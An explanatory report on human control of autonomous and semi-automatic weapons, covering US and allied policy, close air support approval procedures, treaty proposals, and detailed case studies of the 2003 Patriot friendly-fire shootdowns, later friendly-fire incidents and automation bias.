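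In US terms, "in the loop" roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" matches operator-supervised ones. The same weapon can move between the two categories. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which the company has marketed as having an operator on the loop. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still decide whether each attack goes ahead, which would put the operator in the loop.

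DiNapoli argues that the idea of a human "in the loop" helped people discuss simple, linear systems but has become less useful than it was, to the point of being outdated, as systems have grown more complex. This is a good objection where software ranks possible targets long before anyone chooses a weapon, because a person can be "in the loop" for one decision and absent from the one that mattered. The loop terms still indicate whether the weapon will fire if the person doesn't respond, but not how much that person knew.

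### Why US policy asks for judgment

Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not a human in the loop. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague. The right level depends partly on the weapon's surroundings, the time available to engage and the ways the weapon might fail.

There are two decent reasons for this choice. Requiring a person to approve every shot would rule out the automatic mode of a ship's anti-missile gun, which exists because people react too slowly. The timing of a decision is also a poor measure of its quality. An officer who studies a tank formation for ten minutes and then sends a homing munition at it has probably exercised more judgment than an operator with two seconds to press a button, even though the operator decides closer to impact.

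The disadvantage is that "appropriate" is not a fixed standard that anyone can check against. A unit that used to name each target and now names only an area and a target type has removed a decision from every attack, but whether it has broken the policy depends on an argument about what was appropriate.

Pentagon officials have described the human role in different ways. In February 2024, The Washington Times (2024) quoted Craig Martell, then the department's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that he did not think a human in the loop for every autonomous decision was "possible anymore", but that someone would always be accountable. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the Middle East, who wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Cooper was giving an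 assurance about his own operations. The directive would not stop a later commander from acting differently with a weapon that the Pentagon had approved for such use.

Allies use similarly open wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility. Neither phrase corresponds to a single row in the table above.

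### Air strikes near friendly troops

Conventional forces already use something close to a two-person rule in close air support, in which aircraft attack enemies near friendly troops. Under US doctrine, a specially trained controller, usually on the ground with the troops, works with the aircrew in a fixed sequence:

1. The controller describes the target, its location and the position of friendly troops in a standard briefing.
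2. The aircrew read back the critical details, such as the target's location and elevation, so that the controller can catch a mistake.
3. The two sides check that they are talking about the same target.
4. The pilot reports the start of the attack run.
5. The controller gives clearance, and the crew release the weapon if they are also satisfied.

The controller acts for the ground commander, who is responsible for approving the attack. If the bomb will land dangerously close to friendly troops, the commander must accept that risk personally, and the controller passes the commander's initials to the crew. An attack requires both the controller and the crew, but either can call an abort.

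The controller and the crew see different things, which gives this arrangement an advantage over two officers at one missile console. The controller knows where the troops are, and the crew can often see the target area from above. Their mistakes are therefore more likely to be independent, although the check can still fail if both accept the same wrong coordinate.

American doctrine also defines three types of control, which differ in how closely the controller supervises. The strictest requires the controller to see both the aircraft and the target for each attack. In the second, the controller still clears each attack but may rely on someone else's view or on sensors. In the third, one clearance covers several attacks within an engagement, subject to restrictions such as time, place and target. The third type is a precedent for approving a drone's target class and area in advance. However,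 aircrew in close air support still decide whether to release each weapon, even when they bomb coordinates without seeing the target. A drone working alone has no crew to give that second consent.

Agreement among several people does not help much if they are all mistaken in the same way. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Army Ranger recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire, and they hit two fellow Rangers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have helped, but he wants a person to keep the decision in close ground combat.

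### Lawyers, damage estimates and the red card

Strikes that a headquarters plans in advance involve more people. Intelligence staff identify a target and others validate it. Analysts estimate the likely harm to civilians for a particular weapon and aiming point, and if the estimate is high, a more senior commander may have to decide. A lawyer reviews the plan. The Joint Chiefs' 230-page manual on developing targets warns that carelessness can have "negative strategic repercussions" (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

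Only some of the people involved in an attack hold a key, meaning that it can't go ahead without their approval. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes analysts who verify intelligence, legal teams who conduct reviews and commanders who make the final decision. An American military lawyer normally gives advice, and a commander who ignored it would take on a serious legal risk but could still use the weapon. A damage estimate above a set limit works more like a second key, because the junior commander then has no authority to approve the strike alone.

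AI can reduce the number of people in this process without removing any formal approval. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting and planning tool, to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Although most of those 2,000 were probably not there to check one another's work, a smaller staff leaves fewer chances for somebody to recognize a building or question a report before the commander sees the recommendation.

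Coalitions add a national veto, known as the red card. A country that contributes forces has a representative in the coalition's headquarters who can refuse to let those forces take part in a strike that conflicts with national law or policy. This veto is weaker than the dual key on the Thor missile because another ally may fly the mission instead. A refusal stops the attack only when the coalition needs the refusing country's aircraft, bases or airspace.

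The red card works best when the coalition names targets in advance. If an allied headquarters sends a drone to find and attack tanks within a set area, the national representative can object to the area, the time limit or the target type, but will not know which tank the drone will select. A country that wants a veto over each target would have to insist that a person name each one.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

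The Pentagon approved a revised version of its joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report on internal documents the news agency obtained. Under the existing procedures, a human operator initiates each action. The revised text envisages AI systems that could start some steps of the targeting process themselves, under human supervision.

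A defense official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not autonomously select and strike targets, and that military leaders still control each engagement. That could remain true even if software began investigating a suspicious vehicle, gathered images of it and proposed it as a target, because a commander could still decide whether to attack. But software would have made the initial decision to pursue the vehicle, which a person previously made.

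Decision-support software falls largely outside a policy for weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) separates autonomous weapons from AI systems that support decisions, and compares their roles across the phases of targeting. Just Security argues that the definitions in Directive 3000.09 are built around the weapon, so they will not cover most of the autonomy if it lies in the network that finds and recommends targets.

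### Proposals to fix the consent point

Some scholars want rules that state when a person must approve an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* that no single formula suits every weapon. They think letting commanders exercise all their control at the planning stage, as the Netherlands has suggested, is too permissive for weapons that pursue targets unknown at launch, while requiring approval for every shot is too restrictive for defenses against rockets. They propose five levels of control and attach conditions to each.

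| Level | Machine's part | Person's part | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | None in choosing targets | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | Suggests several targets | Chooses which to attack | By default |
| L3 | Selects a target | Must approve before the attack | Planned attacks on known, mapped targets; other targets in structured settings, if a person confirms that no civilians are present |
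| L4 | Selects and attacks | Supervises and can abort | Defense of sites and vehicles with people in them |
| L5 | Selects and attacks | Sets the mission goals beforehand | Never |

States would have to agree internationally on each exception to L1 and L2. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, so they would count in favor of a higher level of human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the person to catch attacks that would break the law, be accountable for the result, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and property.

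The scheme would allow the anti-missile gun on a crewed warship at L4 but forbid the tank-hunting munition from choosing which tanks to attack. It is stricter than US policy in another respect, since Directive 3000.09 also exempts from the senior review supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The scheme would be difficult to enforce because an L3 drone and an L5 drone might differ only by a software setting. An inspector could not determine that setting from the wreckage, and an enemy would have no reason to believe a claim about it.

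Ramos also distinguishes between settings by how hard it is to identify a target. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where little clutter can confuse a sensor. In a city street, a figure at a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. His approach would allow more offensive autonomy at sea than Amoroso and Tamburrini would.

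Welsh (2019), in *Regulating Lethal and Harmful Autonomy*, expressed the disagreement as two draft treaty texts. Both divide targeting into defining a class of targets, selecting a target and engaging it. Both require humans to define the class, an officer to take responsibility before anyone activates the weapon, and logs of the data behind each targeting decision. Only Draft A also requires an officer to confirm each engagement "with a positive act".

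The difference determines whether most offensive autonomous weapons would be legal. A drone that selects and attacks targets within a class that humans have approved would be illegal under Draft A and legal under Draft B. Both drafts would ban weapons that invent their own target classes, though in 2019 Welsh did not believe any existed. Draft A makes exceptions for anti-tank and anti-ship mines, some torpedoes, fast close-in defenses that an officer can stop, and missiles that home in on radar. The last exception would allow the Israeli Harpy, an offensive weapon that searches for its own targets. Welsh included such exceptions to avoid banning weapons that armed forces already field widely, so they reflect what states own more than how much control a person has.

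Cook thinks that existing law does not forbid autonomous weapons outright, but that they differ enough from earlier weapons to need an added standard of "meaningful human control". He calls that standard useless and potentially harmful if left undefined, and proposes judging weapons by time, geography and discernment. Time and geography are easy to measure. A munition that searches one square kilometer for five minutes leaves less to chance than one that searches 100 square kilometers for two hours. Discernment, the ability to tell a proper target from everything else, is harder to measure.

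Limits on target, place and duration, like those SIPRI proposes, also work without a radio link because the operator can set them before launch. They restrict what an early approval can lead to, but the commander cannot learn from them whether a bus has since parked next to the tank. CNAS's principles focus on how forces use these weapons, which makes the commander who sends one out responsible as well as its designers.

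### The UN talks

No treaty requires a person to approve each autonomous attack. States have discussed the subject for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The United Nations called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal. The conference instead gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

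Accounts differ on who was responsible for the block. JURIST names both the United States, which preferred voluntary norms, and Russia, which raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes the block to Russia. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

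The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. The experts now have a mandate to write an instrument, not just to hold more discussions, but the same consensus rule will apply when they finish. Welsh expected Draft B to have the better chance under that rule because it banned nothing that existed. Draft A's requirement that each engagement be approved seems unlikely to get past governments that oppose even a mandate to negotiate.

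### The formation that scattered

In Just Security's example, a commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation spotted by a reconnaissance aircraft, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The swarm counted as semi-autonomous at launch because the commander had named a specific target group. According to Just Security, letting the swarm hunt for the tanks one by one would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and it is unclear whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful attack that followed.

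The original approval quickly loses its meaning as the targets move. For a rough calculation, suppose 12 tanks were last seen *t* hours ago and each can travel at 20 kilometers per hour in any direction. Each tank could now be anywhere within 20*t* kilometers of its old position. Ignoring the initial size of the formation, the search area is *A* = π(20*t*)² square kilometers, so doubling the delay quadruples the area.

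Suppose this part of the battlefield also has one other vehicle per ten square kilometers that the drones can't distinguish from the 12 tanks. These vehicles might be tanks from another enemy unit, friendly tanks or civilian vehicles. The original formation then makes up 12 / (12 + 0.1*A*) of the matching vehicles.

| Time since last sighting | Search area | Share from the original formation |
|---|---|---|
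| 2 minutes | 1.4 km² | 99% |
| 10 minutes | 35 km² | 77% |
| 20 minutes | 140 km² | 46% |

On these assumptions, a drone that attacks the first match it finds after 20 minutes is more likely than not to hit something the commander never approved. The figures are illustrative, and the risk would be lower if the tanks hid in the nearest trees and so covered less ground, or if better sensors misidentified fewer vehicles.

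There are three ways to read the approval. The narrowest is that it ended when the formation broke up, because the commander approved an attack on a group that no longer exists. A broader reading is that it covers the same 12 tanks wherever they go, as long as a sensor has followed them. The broadest is that it covers any tank in the area.

The last two readings differ on whether the drones may attack a thirteenth tank, from a different unit. If they may, the commander has in effect approved a class of targets in an area, and the swarm is working as an autonomous weapon. The 2023 directive requires the senior review for a swarm that the military intends to use this way. If the drones must leave the thirteenth tank alone, they need some way to tell it apart from the other twelve. The second reading fits the directive's wording best, because the directive's examples refer to a "particular"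 formation and a tank that drives into a wood is still the same tank.

Even with continuous tracking, only part of the approval still applies after an enemy tank moves. The tank normally remains a lawful target, but the estimate of civilian harm was for the place where the aircraft saw it. If the formation was in an open field and one tank is now beside an apartment building, nobody has judged whether attacking it there is acceptable. Someone would have to reassess the attack, or the original order would have to prohibit attacks near buildings, assuming the drones can reliably comply.

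Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, a person would probably have to choose each tank, because the tanks have moved from their mapped positions and a swarm is hard to predict. Welsh's Draft A would require an officer to confirm each engagement. Draft B would allow the hunt if the officer had approved tanks as a class and accepted responsibility at activation. That would establish who is responsible for a mistake but would not help prevent one. In close air support, a pilot who found the field empty would call the controller, and they would have to agree on a target again.

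A commander could deal with much of the problem by setting an expiry time on the approval. On the assumptions above, if at least 95 percent of the matching vehicles in the search area must belong to the original formation, the area can be no larger than about 6.3 square kilometers. The tanks could leave it in a little over four minutes. A swarm with a 20-minute flight would therefore need either a scout that keeps the tanks in view or new approval when it arrives. If the enemy shot down the scout and jammed the link, the swarm would have to call off the attack.

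## What went wrong when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003?

US Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq because the batteries mistook the jets for incoming missiles and nobody caught the error in time. The first, a British Tornado, was shot down over Kuwait on March 23, killing both crew members. The second, a US Navy F/A-18, was shot down near Karbala on April 2, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between those dates, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot unit whose radar had locked on to the aircraft.

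In both shootdowns, people had some power to approve or stop the launch, so the cases give some idea of how much a human check helps once a machine has labeled the target.

### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a crewed control station. When the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar transmissions). The computer uses the object's flight path and other features, including its response to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. The battery sends this signal by radio, and a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. A valid reply identifies the aircraft as friendly, but one that doesn't reply could be an enemy or a friend with broken equipment.

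The operating mode determines what happens next, as John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the Patriot and other air defense systems for more than 35 years.

| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| If the crew does nothing | The battery does not fire | The battery fires |
| The crew's part before launch | Authorize the engagement | Halt the engagement if it looks wrong |
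| The crew's part after launch | Abort the missile if necessary | Abort the missile if necessary |

The crew is therefore in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. The launchers have a separate setting, and a launcher on standby can't fire in either mode until someone returns it to ready.

Above the battery, a battalion headquarters coordinates several control stations, and an Air Force authority grants permission to engage. In 2003 there was an important exception for self-defense. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the secretary of defense, wrote that the Patriots' job was to stop ballistic missiles and that they had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Neither of the aircraft they shot down appeared to the crews as an aircraft.

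Engineers adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots work at lower altitudes, where there is much more traffic and an object is easier to misidentify. When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting Iraq's Scud missiles was too fast and complicated for a crew to control step by step. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" and began to trust the automatic mode too much. He described the risks in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the people developing the system and its training did not take his advice.

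### The Tornado

The British account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of an RAF board of inquiry. It gives few exact times, but the order of events is clear:

1. Before engine start, ground crew tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF and found it working. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault.
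2. The Tornado flew its mission over Iraq and headed back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. On the way, the crew checked that their IFF switches were set correctly.
3. As the jet began to descend toward the base, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. A symbol on the battery's screen showed such a missile coming straight at the crew.
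4. The battery interrogated the track by IFF and got no reply.
5. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They launched.
6. At 2:48 a.m. local time, the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men instantly.

Only the battery crew consented to the launch. Others might have prevented it, and the table includes them for that reason.

| Who | What they saw | Time they had | Why the check failed |
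|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew | A missile symbol heading for them and no IFF reply | About a minute | The Army had trained them to trust the system and fire early, and the rules allowed self-defense |
| Battalion headquarters | A wider picture of the airspace than the battery had | The same minute | The battery could reach it only through another battery's radio |
| Tornado crew | Correct switch settings and no warning of a fault | The flight home | They didn't know their IFF had failed, so they had no reason to use the procedure for flying without it |

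The Ministry does not state which mode the battery was in. Its statement that the crew "launched the missile" suggests that they actively ordered the launch. Hawley, however, traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. If the battery was in that mode, it would have fired unless the crew stopped it within a minute, so they could have approved the launch by doing nothing.

The American and British investigators emphasized different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed IFF transponder. CENTCOM found no negligence by the Patriot crew, and the military disciplined nobody. The RAF board agreed that the transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that the crew had followed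 their rules. But the board listed the transponder as only one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned the Patriot.

The British list is more convincing, because a transponder can fail on any flight and the rest of the system should cope with that. Here the fault meant that a descending jet's safety depended on the classification criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

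### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and attacked it, but nobody was hurt. Accounts differ on the damage. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, says the pilot destroyed the battery, while Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes an attack on a radar.

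In this case the Patriot did not fire, and the pilot made the mistaken decision. A controller who knew where the Patriots were could have corrected the mistake, but a pilot who thinks an enemy missile is about to launch has a strong reason not to wait for a second opinion. *Machine Failing* reports that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. White named American Patriots among his main concerns in his last email home, UPI (2003) reported three weeks after his death.

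### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders added a safeguard. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. The Patriots shot down White's aircraft while this safeguard was in force.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the sequence of events from CENTCOM's summary of its investigation. Two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. A Patriot battery reported one of them to its command center as an Iraqi missile, and the center also labeled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front detected what it took to be the same missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery and the troops under its protection. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the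 center ordered the launch of two missiles. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003*, a user-edited record and the only source for a clock time, puts the loss at 12:45 a.m. local time on April 3.

Hawley's version differs on two points. He writes that the ballistic missile on the screen was a false track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars. The Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, turns on its seeker as it nears the target. The seeker found no ballistic missile but detected the F/A-18. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged a jet.

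He also writes that the center's tactical director, the officer running the engagement, did not mean to fire. The director ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired by itself. The director either didn't know about the mode or forgot about it under pressure.

| Who | What they saw | Time they had | Why the check failed |
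|---|---|---|---|
| First battery | A track classified as a missile | Not published | The crew believed the classification and reported it |
| Command center | The first battery's report and the track | Seconds before the second report | Staff labeled it a missile too |
| Second battery | An apparent missile coming toward its own position | Seconds | Its report looked like independent confirmation |
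| Tactical director | Two batteries in agreement | Not published | On Hawley's account, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire |
| Anyone able to abort | A missile in flight and, according to an Army board, enough evidence to stop it | The missile's flight time | Nobody aborted |

CENTCOM's summary and Hawley's account can both be partly right. The summary may have described the order by its effect, and Hawley's team reviewed documents and interviewed people for its own study of the shootdowns. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke standard launch procedures, although CENTCOM's summary gave no details. If Hawley is right about the order, several people agreed they were looking at a missile, but nobody knowingly consented to the launch.

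The Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. CENTCOM said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Five kinds of fault

| Fault | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Very broad criteria matched a descending jet | Radar interference produced a false missile track |
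| Identification equipment | The jet's IFF gave no reply, and the battery had no codes for the unencrypted mode | IFF could not clear the track, because a false track has no transponder |
| Communications | The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States | The links worked well enough to spread the error |
| Training | Crews practiced against generic threats and not on spotting false alarms | Crews learned rote drills and trusted the computer |
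| Command | Planners set return routes without allowing for the Patriots' positions | "Ready" meant "fire" when the batteries were in automatic mode |

Several of these faults had to occur together for the Tornado to be shot down. The RAF board found that an encrypted IFF reply would have prevented the engagement, and that the computer would probably have reclassified the jet if the Patriot crew had waited, because the flight path was about to change. The board also counted the missing codes for the unencrypted mode as a contributory factor, but they probably mattered less, because if the Tornado's IFF had lost power, it might not have answered in that mode either.

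Command was also divided. An air operations center in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defense. A land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's Patriots. Each had liaison staff, but the Tornado's return route still took it toward a battery that could mistake it for a weapon.

Better communications would have helped in the shootdown of White's F/A-18 only if they had brought in different information. The two batteries and the command center involved were in contact with one another but not, it seems, with anyone who could tell them that there was no missile. The Defense Science Board found that "a Patriot battery on the battlefield can be very much alone" because the major air defense systems did not reliably share or match their tracks.

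*Machine Failing* cites Paul Scharre for the finding that operational tests had already shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army had neither fixed the problem nor included it in operator training. The Defense Science Board was also "puzzled" that the encrypted IFF had performed poorly in exercise after exercise without anyone finding a robust fix.

### Nine enemy missiles and 41,000 flights

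The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas the Patriots were defending. The Patriots engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success. The Board called the missile defense a "substantial success" overall, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets, and the two friendly jets made up 18 percent of them, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). *Machine Failing* gives 25 percent, from three incidents in 12 engagements, but this includes the F-16 case, in which the Patriot didn't fire. Hawley's figure better measures how often a launch was a mistake.

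That share was high even though errors were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights) in 30 days, in airspace with some 60 Patriot units, so two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 sorties. With only nine real missiles to shoot at, keeping mistaken launches below 1 percent of the total would have required an error rate below about one in 450,000 sorties. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the Patriots had still shot down two friendly jets, mistakes would have made up about 0.2 percent of engagements.

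The Board made the same point by comparing the number of friendly flights with the number of enemy missiles, about 4,000 to 1. Largely automatic operation and operators who trust the software would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly.

### Would a second approver have saved the aircraft?

Whether requiring a second person's approval would have saved the Tornado depends on where that person would have sat and what would have happened if they hadn't answered. Another soldier at the same console would have had the same training and seen the same symbol and the same lack of a reply from the aircraft, so there is little reason to expect that soldier would have refused.

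An officer at battalion headquarters had a better chance of spotting the mistake. The RAF board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the battery recognize the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. However, the battery would have had to request approval through another battery's radio and receive an answer within a minute.

Requiring the battery to hold fire until headquarters agreed would probably have saved the Tornado, even if headquarters never looked at the track, because the delay would have given the computer time to reclassify it. If the track had been a real missile, the same delay could have killed the Patriot crew. The incident therefore supports waiting when real attacks are rare, but it is only weak evidence that a second person would have judged better.

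The F/A-18 shootdown is the harder case for advocates of a second key, because more people agreed to the engagement than a two-person rule would have required. Two batteries and a command center had all accepted that there was a missile, and the launchers were on standby pending a further decision.

The two batteries' agreement added little because their errors were not independent. *Machine Failing* explains that when Patriot radars near each other tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. The second battery may therefore have helped create the false track it then confirmed. In the earlier arithmetic, for every 10,000 wrongful requests, adding a second, independent approver cut wrongful releases from 100 to 1. If the second approver repeats the first one's mistake nine times out of ten, the number falls only to 90.

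A second approver with a different source of information might have stopped the launch. An Air Force controller who could see two F/A-18s flying home near the supposed missile would have had a reason to question it, but would have had only seconds to decide that two Patriot batteries were both tracking something that wasn't there.

On Hawley's account, another, simpler remedy would have been to require explicit consent to each engagement. Bringing the launchers to ready would then not have fired anything, and the tactical director would have had the second look he or she wanted. But with two batteries reporting an incoming missile, the director might well have approved the shot anyway.

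### What the military changed

The first change came after White's death, when the Air Force took away the Patriots' authority to engage anything without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley writes that this in effect took them "out of the fight", since a ballistic missile often arrives before anybody can obtain permission. The Patriots did not fire again during the invasion, and by luck Iraq sent no more ballistic missiles for them to intercept. The rule prevented further mistakes, but nobody learned how much harm it would have done in a real attack. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

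The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator to explicitly consent to each engagement. It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. The Army also added oversight of the decisions that lead to a launch. Instructors now train crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teach them how to question the computer's classification.

The RAF's reviewing commander recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. Either might have alerted the Tornado's crew to a problem. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way.

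Hawley judged that these changes helped but fell short. He thought the most important was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right. But the Army did not substantially lengthen training, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became expert. His team had shown that a course built around deliberate practice worked well with an operational unit. The Army let units buy the extra training equipment but largely ignored the new teaching method. Mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

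The Defense Science Board wanted more operator involvement and control. Hawley agreed with the aim but was less confident that it would work, because people are bad at watching a machine for long periods and then stepping in at the right moment. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army Research Laboratory's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argued that a supervised system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He called the crews' uncritical trust in the system "automation bias", which researchers have also studied in experiments.

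*Machine Failing* is even more skeptical of relying on operators, arguing that experienced crews would also have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. It blames a development process in which real users tested the system only when its design was almost impossible to change. Hawley criticizes the development process in much the same way. The Tornado case partly supports the point about operators, since the Patriot crew had nothing on the screen to contradict the missile symbol. However, the RAF board thought that a fuller air picture and training on false alarms would have helped, and an army can provide both without redesigning the weapon.

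Hawley wants to keep automatic modes. He writes that a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that insisted on approving each shot.

### USS Gettysburg and the 2026 Iran war

A US Navy cruiser made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024. USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman during attacks by Yemen's Houthi forces. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which describes the Navy's investigation, reports that one missile hit its target after both crew had ejected, and the other passed one or two plane-lengths behind the second jet. The ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

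The identification friend or foe (IFF) system also failed when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18. The crew didn't know that it was down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and the data link that shares aircraft positions had been unreliable for weeks. Observers on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The captain himself decided to shoot, so a crew can make this kind of error without an automatic firing mode.

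Task & Purpose reported that investigators concluded that the decision to engage was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that people at several levels could have prevented it. A military lawyer with the carrier's strike group noticed friendly tracks where others had reported a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes, meaning that the captain's team did not challenge him strongly enough. The Navy relieved the captain, spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the Aegis combat system and began retraining crews.

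Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es on the night of March 1, 2026, US Eastern time, in the largest friendly-fire loss of the war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the shootdowns to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and says Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones at the time. The Wall Street Journal reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the F-15Es, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), although CENTCOM's wording suggests a ground battery. CENTCOM declined to comment during its investigation. If the newspaper's account is correct, the closest parallel from 2003 is the F-16 pilot who fired on the Patriot.

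On December 4, 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected over the Strait of Hormuz after what CENTCOM called, in a preliminary assessment, "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*). It is not yet clear whether a weapon hit the jet.

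## Does a person who approves a machine's recommendation really decide?

A person who approves a machine's recommendation sometimes really decides, but in experiments, people often accept wrong advice from a machine, and some abandon their own correct answer to do so. An approval guards against the machine's mistakes only if the person is much more likely to refuse a wrong recommendation than a right one. For example, a reviewer who refuses 2 percent of recommendations at random, whether they are right or wrong, adds delay but no protection.

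A military can't judge its reviewers by their approval rate alone. If 98 of a targeting program's 100 recommendations are right, a perfect reviewer would approve those 98, and a careless one might approve the same number. To tell the reviewers apart, the military has to check what each did with the two wrong recommendations.

### Too much trust and too little

Hawley saw automation bias in Patriot crews, who accepted the computer's output without checking it enough. This bias leads to two kinds of error. A drone operator makes an error of commission by approving an attack on a tractor because the software labeled it a tank, even though the camera picture suggests otherwise. If the operator overlooks a bus beside a real tank because the software didn't flag it, that is an error of omission.

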